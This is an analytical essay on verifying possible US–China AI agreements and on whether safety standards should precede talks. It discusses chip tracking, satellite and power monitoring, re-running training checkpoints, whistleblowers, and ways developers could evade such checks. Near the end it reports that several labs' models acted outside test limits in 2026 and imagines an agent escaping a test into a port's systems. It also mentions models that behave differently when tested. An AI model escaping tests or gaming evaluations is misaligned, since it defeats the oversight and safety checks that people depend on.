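An auditor can examine only what somebody has declared. A developer could open its offices to inspectors while training a dangerous model in a rented building elsewhere. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, rejects bargaining with China over the pace of AI development. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. He contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

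CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that if Americans paused, the Chinese would "race ahead". In May he had been more open to narrower agreements. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, he thought the two countries might agree on new cyber standards, since neither wanted "rogue actors" to misuse AI. A pause is much harder to check than a testing standard because inspectors would have to show that nobody in China was training a large model. For a testing standard, they would mostly need evidence about particular models.

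Some researchers disagree with Sacks. The Substack post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that governments can verify compliance with rules on AI development, but calls for public support to build the tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) says an agreement may be politically possible only if governments can check each other's compliance. The team, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined five families of possible agreements and said an ideal scheme would also protect both sides' most important secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make such a scheme possible.

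### What an audit can miss

A developer might not declare a model at all. It might declare the model but misdescribe the training, for example by leaving out data on dangerous viruses or answers it copied from a competitor's chatbot. Or it might describe everything honestly, pass the audit and then give its customers a different version of the model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper released before formal peer review, lists four things inspectors would have to establish. The company must have described its declared computing accurately, the declared work must follow the rules, the company must do no undeclared work in its known data centres, and it must have no hidden ones. A cheater will exploit whichever of these inspectors check least well, so excellent checks on declared models do little good if a hidden data centre is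 easy to run.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of checks: security features in chips, taps on data-centre networks, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could cover the whole problem alone, so the scheme could survive the failure of one. But they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The scheme also covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months.

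Much of this work builds on a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. He suggested tracking chips from the factory, having them log traces of what they compute, and re-running parts of the declared training on computers that both sides trust.

### Counting the chips

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a large model, and few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could use those companies' production records to trace each new chip to its buyer, then visit a random sample of buyers to check whether the chips were still there. They would then have a register of who holds how many chips, and where.

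Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible for new chips, but chips already sold are harder to find. They cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

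A million chips would be enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 10,000. If the chips were Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, each cluster could reach the American legal threshold of 10^26 operations in just under ten months.

A register would mainly take up inspectors' time, and manufacturers would have to reveal their sales. A cheater could buy through shell companies, divert chips in transit or report working chips as scrapped. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. But China has known chip factories, and Beijing would have to admit inspectors to those as well. Otherwise the register would mostly cover American-designed chips, whose exports Washington already controls.

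### Satellites and electricity records

Inspectors can also look for the data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and must remove the same amount of heat. It needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but usually has large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. Anyone with satellite images can look for this cooling equipment without asking the other government, which makes satellite observation one of the cheapest methods and one of the few ready now.

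It works much less well on small sites. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

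Electricity records help because a data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Inspectors looking for a 100-kilowatt site, which could run about 100 H100s, would have to pick it out from millions of ordinary commercial customers. They would also need the local utility's records, which in China means getting help from the government they are checking. A site with its own generators might not appear in those records.

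A determined government could hide larger sites too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which researchers try to defeat an inspection scheme. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one way to evade inspection and concludes that an underwater site could handle a training run on the scale of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Chips need frequent repair during a large training run, and repairing them underwater is extremely difficult. Mines would be easier to use, and ordinary industrial buildings easier still, because the trucks and workers would attract no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

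### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can check a developer's account of how it trained a declared model. A developer saves copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. It would give inspectors these checkpoints with the training data and code, ideally on guarded computers that neither side could use to steal them. The inspectors would pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the earlier one and see whether it produced the later one. Small differences are normal, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips.

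Random checks can catch a lot of cheating at modest cost. Suppose a developer declares many thousands of workloads, such as training runs and experiments, and misdescribes 1 per cent of them. Inspectors choose 300 at random. If a check always exposes a false description, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent.

If each of the 300 checks exposes a false description only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 78 per cent. If the checks are perfect but the developer misdescribes only one workload in a thousand, it is about 26 per cent. If the developer runs its forbidden training at an undeclared site, that work is not on the list, so the inspectors could not select it however many checks they made.

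A developer could also join the innocent first half of one training run to the second half of another and present them as a single run. Random checks would probably miss this, because every segment except the one at the join would pass. If the run had 10,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 3 per cent chance of hitting the false one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also checking every segment with a test that needs little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

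A developer could also cheat in more sophisticated ways, by doctoring the data or the code. For instance, a program could appear to train a model while copying in finished weights hidden in the training data. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the data, so that the developer cannot arrange either to produce a chosen result. They can also test whether the model has memorized its most recent training data best, as is normal. But inspectors cannot fix a random order in advance for some reinforcement learning, because the model generates new data during training. This is a serious limitation, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

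A hundred H100s could re-run 300 of 10,000 equal segments of Kimi K2's training, or 3 per cent of the original computation, in just under a month. The guarded computers would cost extra. Researchers have tested the method only in limited experiments, so it is not ready for use against a hostile government.

### Accounting for the remaining computer time

Inspectors who have confirmed the declared training runs still need to know whether the same data centre did anything else. They can measure how long its chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the servers, and compare this with the time the declared work should have taken:

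chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the developer achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, so the inspectors' estimate of it matters a great deal.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s running for 90 days provides 21.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer declares a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. If the inspectors assume 40 per cent utilisation, the run accounts for about 21 million chip-hours, and nothing looks wrong. But if the developer's engineers had reached 50 per cent, the run would have taken only 16.8 million, leaving 4.8 million chip-hours. That is enough for about 8.5 × 10^24 further operations, nearly three times the number used to train Kimi K2. The inspectors could assume a higher utilisation, but then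 an honest developer with less skilled engineers would appear to be hiding something.

A cheater could also pad the account by claiming to have run an experiment five times when it ran it once. Inspectors can look for duplicates, but they will find it harder to spot a program full of useless calculations that the developer never performed. Meters could be quite simple, but a precise check might require one for every chip, which would mean millions of meters. One meter per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

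Network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, would give inspectors more detail. The inspectors would check whether this traffic matched the declared work. A connection between servers may carry about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only a sample. Connections between individual chips are roughly ten times faster, and adding a tap there would mean redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

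According to Baker and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to prove from a data centre's traffic that it ran only the declared program. A developer could encrypt the traffic or move data over a cable that the inspectors had missed. Developers would also worry that the taps were spying devices, so both governments would have to examine the design and take random samples apart. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on a closely related kind of device, a tiny fraction of the cost of a single large data centre.

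### Is the deployed model the audited one?

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer can calculate from a file with very little computation. If anyone changes even one of a model's trillion parameters, the fingerprint changes completely, and creating a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. An auditor can record the fingerprint of the weights it tested and compare it with that of the weights in use.

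Auditors can already check that a released open-weight model is the one they tested. An American auditor who tested Moonshot's weights before release, for example, could download the published file and compare the two. Users can still alter their own copies, but the developer could not secretly substitute another version.

A closed developer could show the auditor the right fingerprint but run a different model for its customers. Secure chips could prevent this by signing a certificate stating which model produced each answer. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of this already exists, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD processors. If a flaw was in the hardware itself, owners might have to replace the chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost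 $120 billion.

Inspectors could instead save a random sample of customers' questions and the model's answers, then run the same questions through the audited weights on a trusted computer and compare the answers. This could work without new chips, but someone would have to store private conversations securely. A developer might also route questions about weapons to a safer model and everything else to the model it wanted to hide, so inspectors would need to check the program that chooses between models as well as the weights. The fingerprint would not reveal this routing or a change to the filters around the model, because neither alters the weights.

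### People who would know

None of these hardware methods would reveal that a company had left a bad test result or an incident out of its reports. A dangerous test may need only a few chips for a few hours, which falls within the margin of error when inspectors are accounting for thousands of chips. Inspectors are more likely to learn about an omission from the people who ran the test.

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If 287 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. If only 20 people knew, it would be 18 per cent. But the chances would not be independent, because everyone who knew would face the same threats and rewards. A cheating company would also choose a few loyal employees, and it would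 need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the engineering.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, accept anonymous reports and perhaps offer rewards. They could also interview people separately and look for contradictions. To protect trade secrets in these interviews, the two sides would agree on a narrow list of subjects beforehand, and citizens of other countries could ask the questions.

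Such programmes are cheap and need no new technology, so governments could start them quickly. Their reliability is much less certain, especially in China. An engineer in Hangzhou who told American inspectors about a hidden model might face prosecution for revealing state secrets, and he might not trust a promise from Beijing to exempt such reports. American employees have more legal protection, but they too could hesitate to report their company to a Chinese inspector.

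Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared models without the other side's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting employees and breaking into computers. But an agency might refuse to show anyone the evidence it found this way, because that could expose its source, and other countries would then have to trust its claim without seeing the evidence.

### Why nuclear inspectors had an easier job

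Sacks is right that Cold War inspectors had an easier task. American and Soviet negotiators mostly limited large objects such as missiles, launchers and bombers, which inspectors could count at declared bases. Satellites could detect new ones. Under New START, the last major treaty of this kind, the United States and Russia could each deploy 1,550 strategic warheads and carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures uranium and plutonium by weight, and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

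*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares several methods of governing AI with the IAEA's methods. A chip register resembles the agency's nuclear material accounts, electricity monitoring resembles its environmental sampling, and controls on chip supply resemble limits on enrichment. The comparison works best for chips, because they are physical objects that few companies can make.

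The nuclear comparison is much weaker for the models. A developer can make a perfect copy of a model in minutes, so inspectors who had counted every declared model could not show that there were no others. The 8-kilogram figure also stays the same from year to year, while better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, so a limit that covers only large data centres today may have to cover much smaller ones in a few years. Nuclear inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build one, but an AI inspector may need to handle data and code that a competitor wants.

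Nuclear inspections have also missed undeclared work. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but did not find a secret weapons programme partly at the same site. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement that gives inspectors broader access in countries that accept it. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has still often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Arms control was useful despite these failures, so an AI agreement could be worth having even if it were not perfectly verifiable.

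### What inspectors could check now

Whether Sacks is right depends on the promise that the other side has made.

| Rule | How to check it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and test results | Read them | Now |
| Publish the same open weights that the auditor tested | Compare fingerprints | Now |
| Declare every data centre above about 10 megawatts | Satellites, sales records and intelligence | Now, unless someone deliberately hides one |
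| Report every serious incident and bad test result | Company logs, interviews and whistleblowers | Now, but with uncertain reliability |
| Describe a training run accurately | Re-run random parts of it | Needs more research and trusted computers |
| Give customers only the audited version of a closed model | Certificates from secure chips, or re-run a sample of answers | Needs better hardware or a trusted way to store conversations |
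| Do no undeclared training in a declared data centre | Power sensors and network taps | Needs new devices and probably years of research |
| Do no undeclared training anywhere, even at small sites | Intelligence and whistleblowers | No reliable method |

Estimates of when the harder checks will be feasible are guesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes its own feasibility estimates as rough and the field as at an early stage.

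Sacks's claim is right about the last rule in the table, which a complete halt to AI development would depend on. It is wrong about the first two rules and too sweeping about the rest. Most of what an advocate of reciprocal standards wants is in the upper half of the table, although a suspicious government would probably care most about the lower half.

Inspectors can more easily enforce a rule that covers only the models that take the most computing power to train. The American threshold of 10^26 operations is fairly easy to enforce because a developer needs about 10,000 H100s for most of a year to reach it, and satellites can usually find a site of that size if nobody has disguised it. But no Chinese model appears to have crossed that threshold. If Washington lowered it to about 3 × 10^24 to cover models like Kimi K2, a developer could train such a model in about three months with 1,000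 H100s, at a site that would look like a supermarket in satellite images.

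## Whether equivalence should come before negotiation

In a post of 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, came closer than anyone else to publicly making safety standards a precondition for talks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes the post's two conditions. The two countries had to distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies". The post suggested that Washington investigate American companies and have third parties audit them before asking China to restrict model releases or disclose risks.

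The post asked American companies to obey American rules, not Chinese ones, and Beijing did not make this a condition for talks. The two governments held their first exchange three weeks later without any such audit. Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He made American restraint depend on Chinese restraint, but he still went to the talks.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or timetable. Either government could still refuse to negotiate the guardrails until the other's companies meet some standard.

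### The case for a precondition

Companies already subject to safety rules have an obvious interest in making equivalence a precondition. Sacks warned in June that the United States could lose the AI race if it created "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He put the American lead at six to nine months (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). On his figures, a one-month review delay for American models would use up between a ninth and a sixth of that lead if Chinese developers faced no delay. Chinese companies could make a similar complaint about their wait for the CAC's approval.

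But refusing to talk does not reduce anyone's costs. American companies would still have to follow American rules while their Chinese competitors did not, so they would gain only if the demand for equivalence succeeded.

A precondition can also test good faith, because promises are easy to make. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now researches AI policy, describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A government that doesn't mean what it says is less likely to make Alibaba or OpenAI hire an auditor, because doing so costs money and may embarrass the company.

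Finally, a precondition could stop one side from using talks to buy time. Kimmel reports that American hawks think long negotiations preserve the status quo, which is probably what Beijing wants in some fields. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as looking responsible or delaying binding rules. The dispute over audit inspections partly supports the hawks, since China gave way only after Congress set a deadline. But the regulators kept negotiating as the deadline approached, so the case is a better precedent for attaching a penalty to talks than for refusing to hold them.

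### What compliance and refusal would reveal

How good a test of good faith this is depends on how easily a government can fake compliance. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Beijing is sincere, meaning that it really intends to hold its companies to the standard. A sincere government complies with the precondition with probability 0.6, and an insincere one manages to look compliant with probability 0.4. If Beijing appears to comply, the chance that it is sincere becomes

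(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Washington has learned very little from demanding a major change in Chinese policy and apparently getting it. If better verification cuts the insincere government's chance of passing to 0.05, the same calculation gives 0.92.

| Situation | Sincere government complies | Insincere government appears to comply | Chance of sincerity after compliance | Chance of sincerity after refusal |
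|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verification | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Strong verification | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Strong verification that a sincere government also dislikes | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

Refusal is weaker evidence about a government's sincerity than verified compliance. Even with strong verification, Washington should give a government that refuses a 30 per cent chance of being sincere. A sincere Chinese government might refuse because it suspects an attempt to contain China or does not want foreigners near state secrets. A sincere American government might refuse because Congress would not pass the necessary law.

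The last row covers the case in which strict checks also deter sincere governments. A refusal is then almost no evidence about sincerity, and governments refuse more than four times in five. A negotiator who treated every refusal as proof of bad faith would turn away 70 per cent of sincere governments. These probabilities are invented. Beijing could run the same calculation about Washington.

### A standard the demanding country may lack

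If American officials demanded that Chinese companies report AI accidents to their government, Chinese officials could ask which federal law requires this of OpenAI. Lee and Hedlin note that none does. The AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but not to telling a regulator about them.

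The Chinese version has the same weakness. Yuyuan Tantian wants third-party audits of American companies, but Chinese rules let a developer assess itself. In a commentary published by The Korea Times, columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing should first demand more of its own industry if it wants to help set global rules.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, responded to the post by saying that the United States had already mostly met the condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and the Illinois audit law. That assessment is too generous, because the Illinois audits do not start until 2028 and the administration has kept its framework for reviewing new models secret.

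A government can avoid the charge of hypocrisy by demanding only what it already enforces at home. For the United States, this would mean the duties in state law, which do not yet include audits. Alternatively, Congress could pass an audit law first, which would also answer Yuyuan Tantian's criticism.

### A veto for the other side

If talks cannot begin until China complies, China can prevent them by not complying. If Beijing prefers the status quo, a precondition meant to stop it from stalling could let it stall indefinitely without conceding anything. Beijing has been willing to forgo talks before, suspending military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

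An advocate of the precondition could reply that China wants these talks and will make concessions to get them. That is partly true. Chinese officials want other countries to treat China as an equal in setting AI standards, and people at July's AI conference in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that export controls and blacklists were now their main grievance. The goodwill gesture they requested most often was removing Chinese companies from the blacklists.

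But many Americans who favour talks would keep those subjects out. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that Washington should walk away if Chinese officials only want to trade safety promises for chips, because a half-hearted concession would not produce real safety work. If the talks offer China nothing on chips, threatening to withhold the talks is a weak threat. Washington would then need a separate penalty to back a precondition, such as a ban on hosting uncertified models, which it could impose during talks.

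### A demand to stay behind

A country that is behind in AI may see a demand for safety standards as an attempt to keep it behind. Kimmel compares AI to nuclear weapons, on which China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating limits from a weaker position. Imran Khalid, in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), argues that Washington cannot expect China to give up capabilities that the United States is putting to use. He cites a report that the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations.

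This is a strong objection to a pause or a limit on capability, which would freeze the existing order, but a weaker one to a testing rule, because Moonshot could test a model for biological risks and still build a better one next year. Testing does use computing power that Chinese companies say they lack, so they could fairly ask for a standard that scales with the size of the developer. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) support the talks but warn, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, against using them to press China to restrict open-weight models, since Beijing would see this as an attack on its companies' competitiveness.

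Americans could raise a similar objection to the Chinese conditions. Yuyuan Tantian wants American companies to publish the rules of their "identification mechanisms", which probably means how Anthropic's Claude Code detects where its users are. China's industry ministry has called this detection a security backdoor. Anthropic could say that publishing the rules would help people evade its ban on Chinese users and copy its models.

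### Compliance that only talks would let anyone check

Nobody can audit the other country's companies until its government agrees to admit inspectors. Requiring proof of audited compliance before negotiations is therefore close to circular, because the two sides have to negotiate before anyone can check compliance.

The objection does not apply to published rules. It applies only partly to disclosures and open-weight models, because outsiders can read the reports and repeat the tests but cannot see what a developer left out. It applies almost completely to closed models, internal incidents and audits. Most leading American models are closed, so a Chinese official has good reason to want to negotiate access before accepting any claim about American compliance.

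The numbers in the calculation also depend on what the precondition requires. Requiring developers of open-weight models to publish their results on an agreed set of tests might come close to the strong verification case, because foreign laboratories can rerun the tests. Complete incident reporting is much closer to the weak case. The only preconditions worth setting before talks are therefore quite modest, and they don't address most of what makes Washington suspicious.

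### Talking first

Most published proposals would start with talks. In the version that Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls "AI safety in parallel", each country adopts safeguards for its own security, regardless of what the other does, and the two sides meet to compare methods. Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a risk, American specialists can ask detailed questions and will often discover whether anyone has thought seriously about it. If a sincere government is twice as likely as an insincere one to give good answers, such answers raise the estimated probability that the government is sincere from 0.5 to 0.67. Unverified compliance raises it less, and talks can begin without new legislation.

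As Sheehan accepts, good answers show what the other side understands, not what it intends to do. The talks also need participants who can answer the questions. In Geneva in 2024, the American delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to include senior officials and technical experts.

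Chinese officials and experts have also mostly asked for talks without prior tests. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to *China US launch AI dialogue*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. A Chinese proposal quoted by the Center for American Progress goes further than most American offers by calling for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

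Yuyuan Tantian insisted that all parties jointly draw the line between threats and competition, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reported. That demand is also circular as a condition for talks, because the two sides could hardly draw the line together without talking, but it makes sense as the first item on the agenda.

### Matched steps and rules that lapse

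The two governments could instead take small steps at the same time. In the first month, each could publish its own tests of gpt-oss and Kimi K3. In the second, each could give the other a report on one past incident. After that, each could require its leading developers to publish cyber and biological test results. Unlike in Sheehan's approach, each government would take the next step only if the other had completed the last one.

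Small steps limit what either side can lose, and each success adds evidence. If each step were as weak a test as unverified compliance, with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, three successful steps would multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, and raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.77. This assumes the steps are independent tests, but an insincere government might well take three easy steps and stop at the first hard one, so the steps need to get harder fairly quickly.

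A country could also act alone but let its rule expire unless the other matched it. Congress might require a 30-day government review before American companies release their most capable models, and end the requirement after two years if China had no comparable review. This would protect American companies better than refusing to talk, because their costs would fall if China did nothing. China might also want the American rule to stay in force. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably fears an uncontrollable model from an American laboratory more than one from its own.

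An expiry clause suits a waiting period, whose main drawback is that competitors can catch up. It is a poor fit for incident reporting, because the US government needs to know about OpenAI's accidents whatever China does. The Center for American Progress even wants American companies to publish their research on keeping models under control without a matching Chinese commitment, since Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

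### Exchanging test methods

The narrowest option is to exchange test methods and incident reports without imposing duties on any company. Daniel Castro argues in ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) that the two countries can cooperate on technical safety without shared laws or aligned regulations. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing" at a Brookings event in October, starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Sheehan suggested discussing how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that models cannot escape.

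*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in cooperation between rivals in general, some exchanges are more dangerous than others. A detailed test of whether a model can design a new pathogen may help someone train a model to do it. Officials could discuss how they organise such tests without handing over the questions.

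Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants more from the talks, including agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much for a first stage. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. An exchange would not satisfy anyone who wants Chinese companies audited, but the two countries would have to agree on test methods anyway to recognize each other's audits.

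### What former negotiators consider feasible

Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for the talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, and on its value in reducing serious risks.

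Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility, namely nuclear risk and using new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- help that models could give with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
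- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

The sample is tiny, and Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals. The seven former officials were all American, so their answers do not show what Chinese negotiators would accept. The poll asked about topics rather than preconditions, but if experienced negotiators doubt that talks can make progress on most AI topics, they would presumably be more doubtful that China would change its law as a condition of talks.

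### What the incident channel needs from companies

The channel that the two governments agreed in September depends on developers detecting incidents and reporting them to their own governments, so domestic rules requiring this have to come early. Suppose an OpenAI agent escapes from a test and enters the computer system of a Chinese port. OpenAI would have to notice and tell the federal government, though American law probably would not require it to. An American official would then have to judge that it was an accident and call Beijing, where someone would have to answer and be able to reach the port. Moonshot might have no clearer duty to report under Chinese rules if its agent entered an American port's system. Both cases are plausible, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot all acted outside the intended limits of tests in 2026, according to the German Marshall Fund's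 *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026).

Lee and Hedlin conclude that companies in neither country now supply the information the channel needs. They want Washington to publish its framework for testing frontier models and make it binding, or to pass the FRONTIER Act. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for companies to report breaches and attacks, but it is not a regulator and cannot compel anyone to use them. Lee and Hedlin want Chinese authorities to require companies to have internal safety-testing teams, provide enough computing power for tests, and test models before release. The CAC would set the form of the reports.

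Somebody in each government also has to understand the reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has yet combined technical testing, national-security authority and diplomacy in one structure. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposes including China's police and security ministries and its military in the dialogue, because civilian regulators could not deal with some of the most serious risks. He drafted the proposal with OpenAI's Astra.

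The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Without a shared definition, each government could accuse the other of hiding incidents.

Even a well-designed line can go unanswered. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test calls and exchanges about minor incidents would help build that habit and show early on whether companies were reporting to their own governments. Washington and Beijing could agree to open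 the channel only once both have made such reporting compulsory, and in the meantime negotiate what companies must report.
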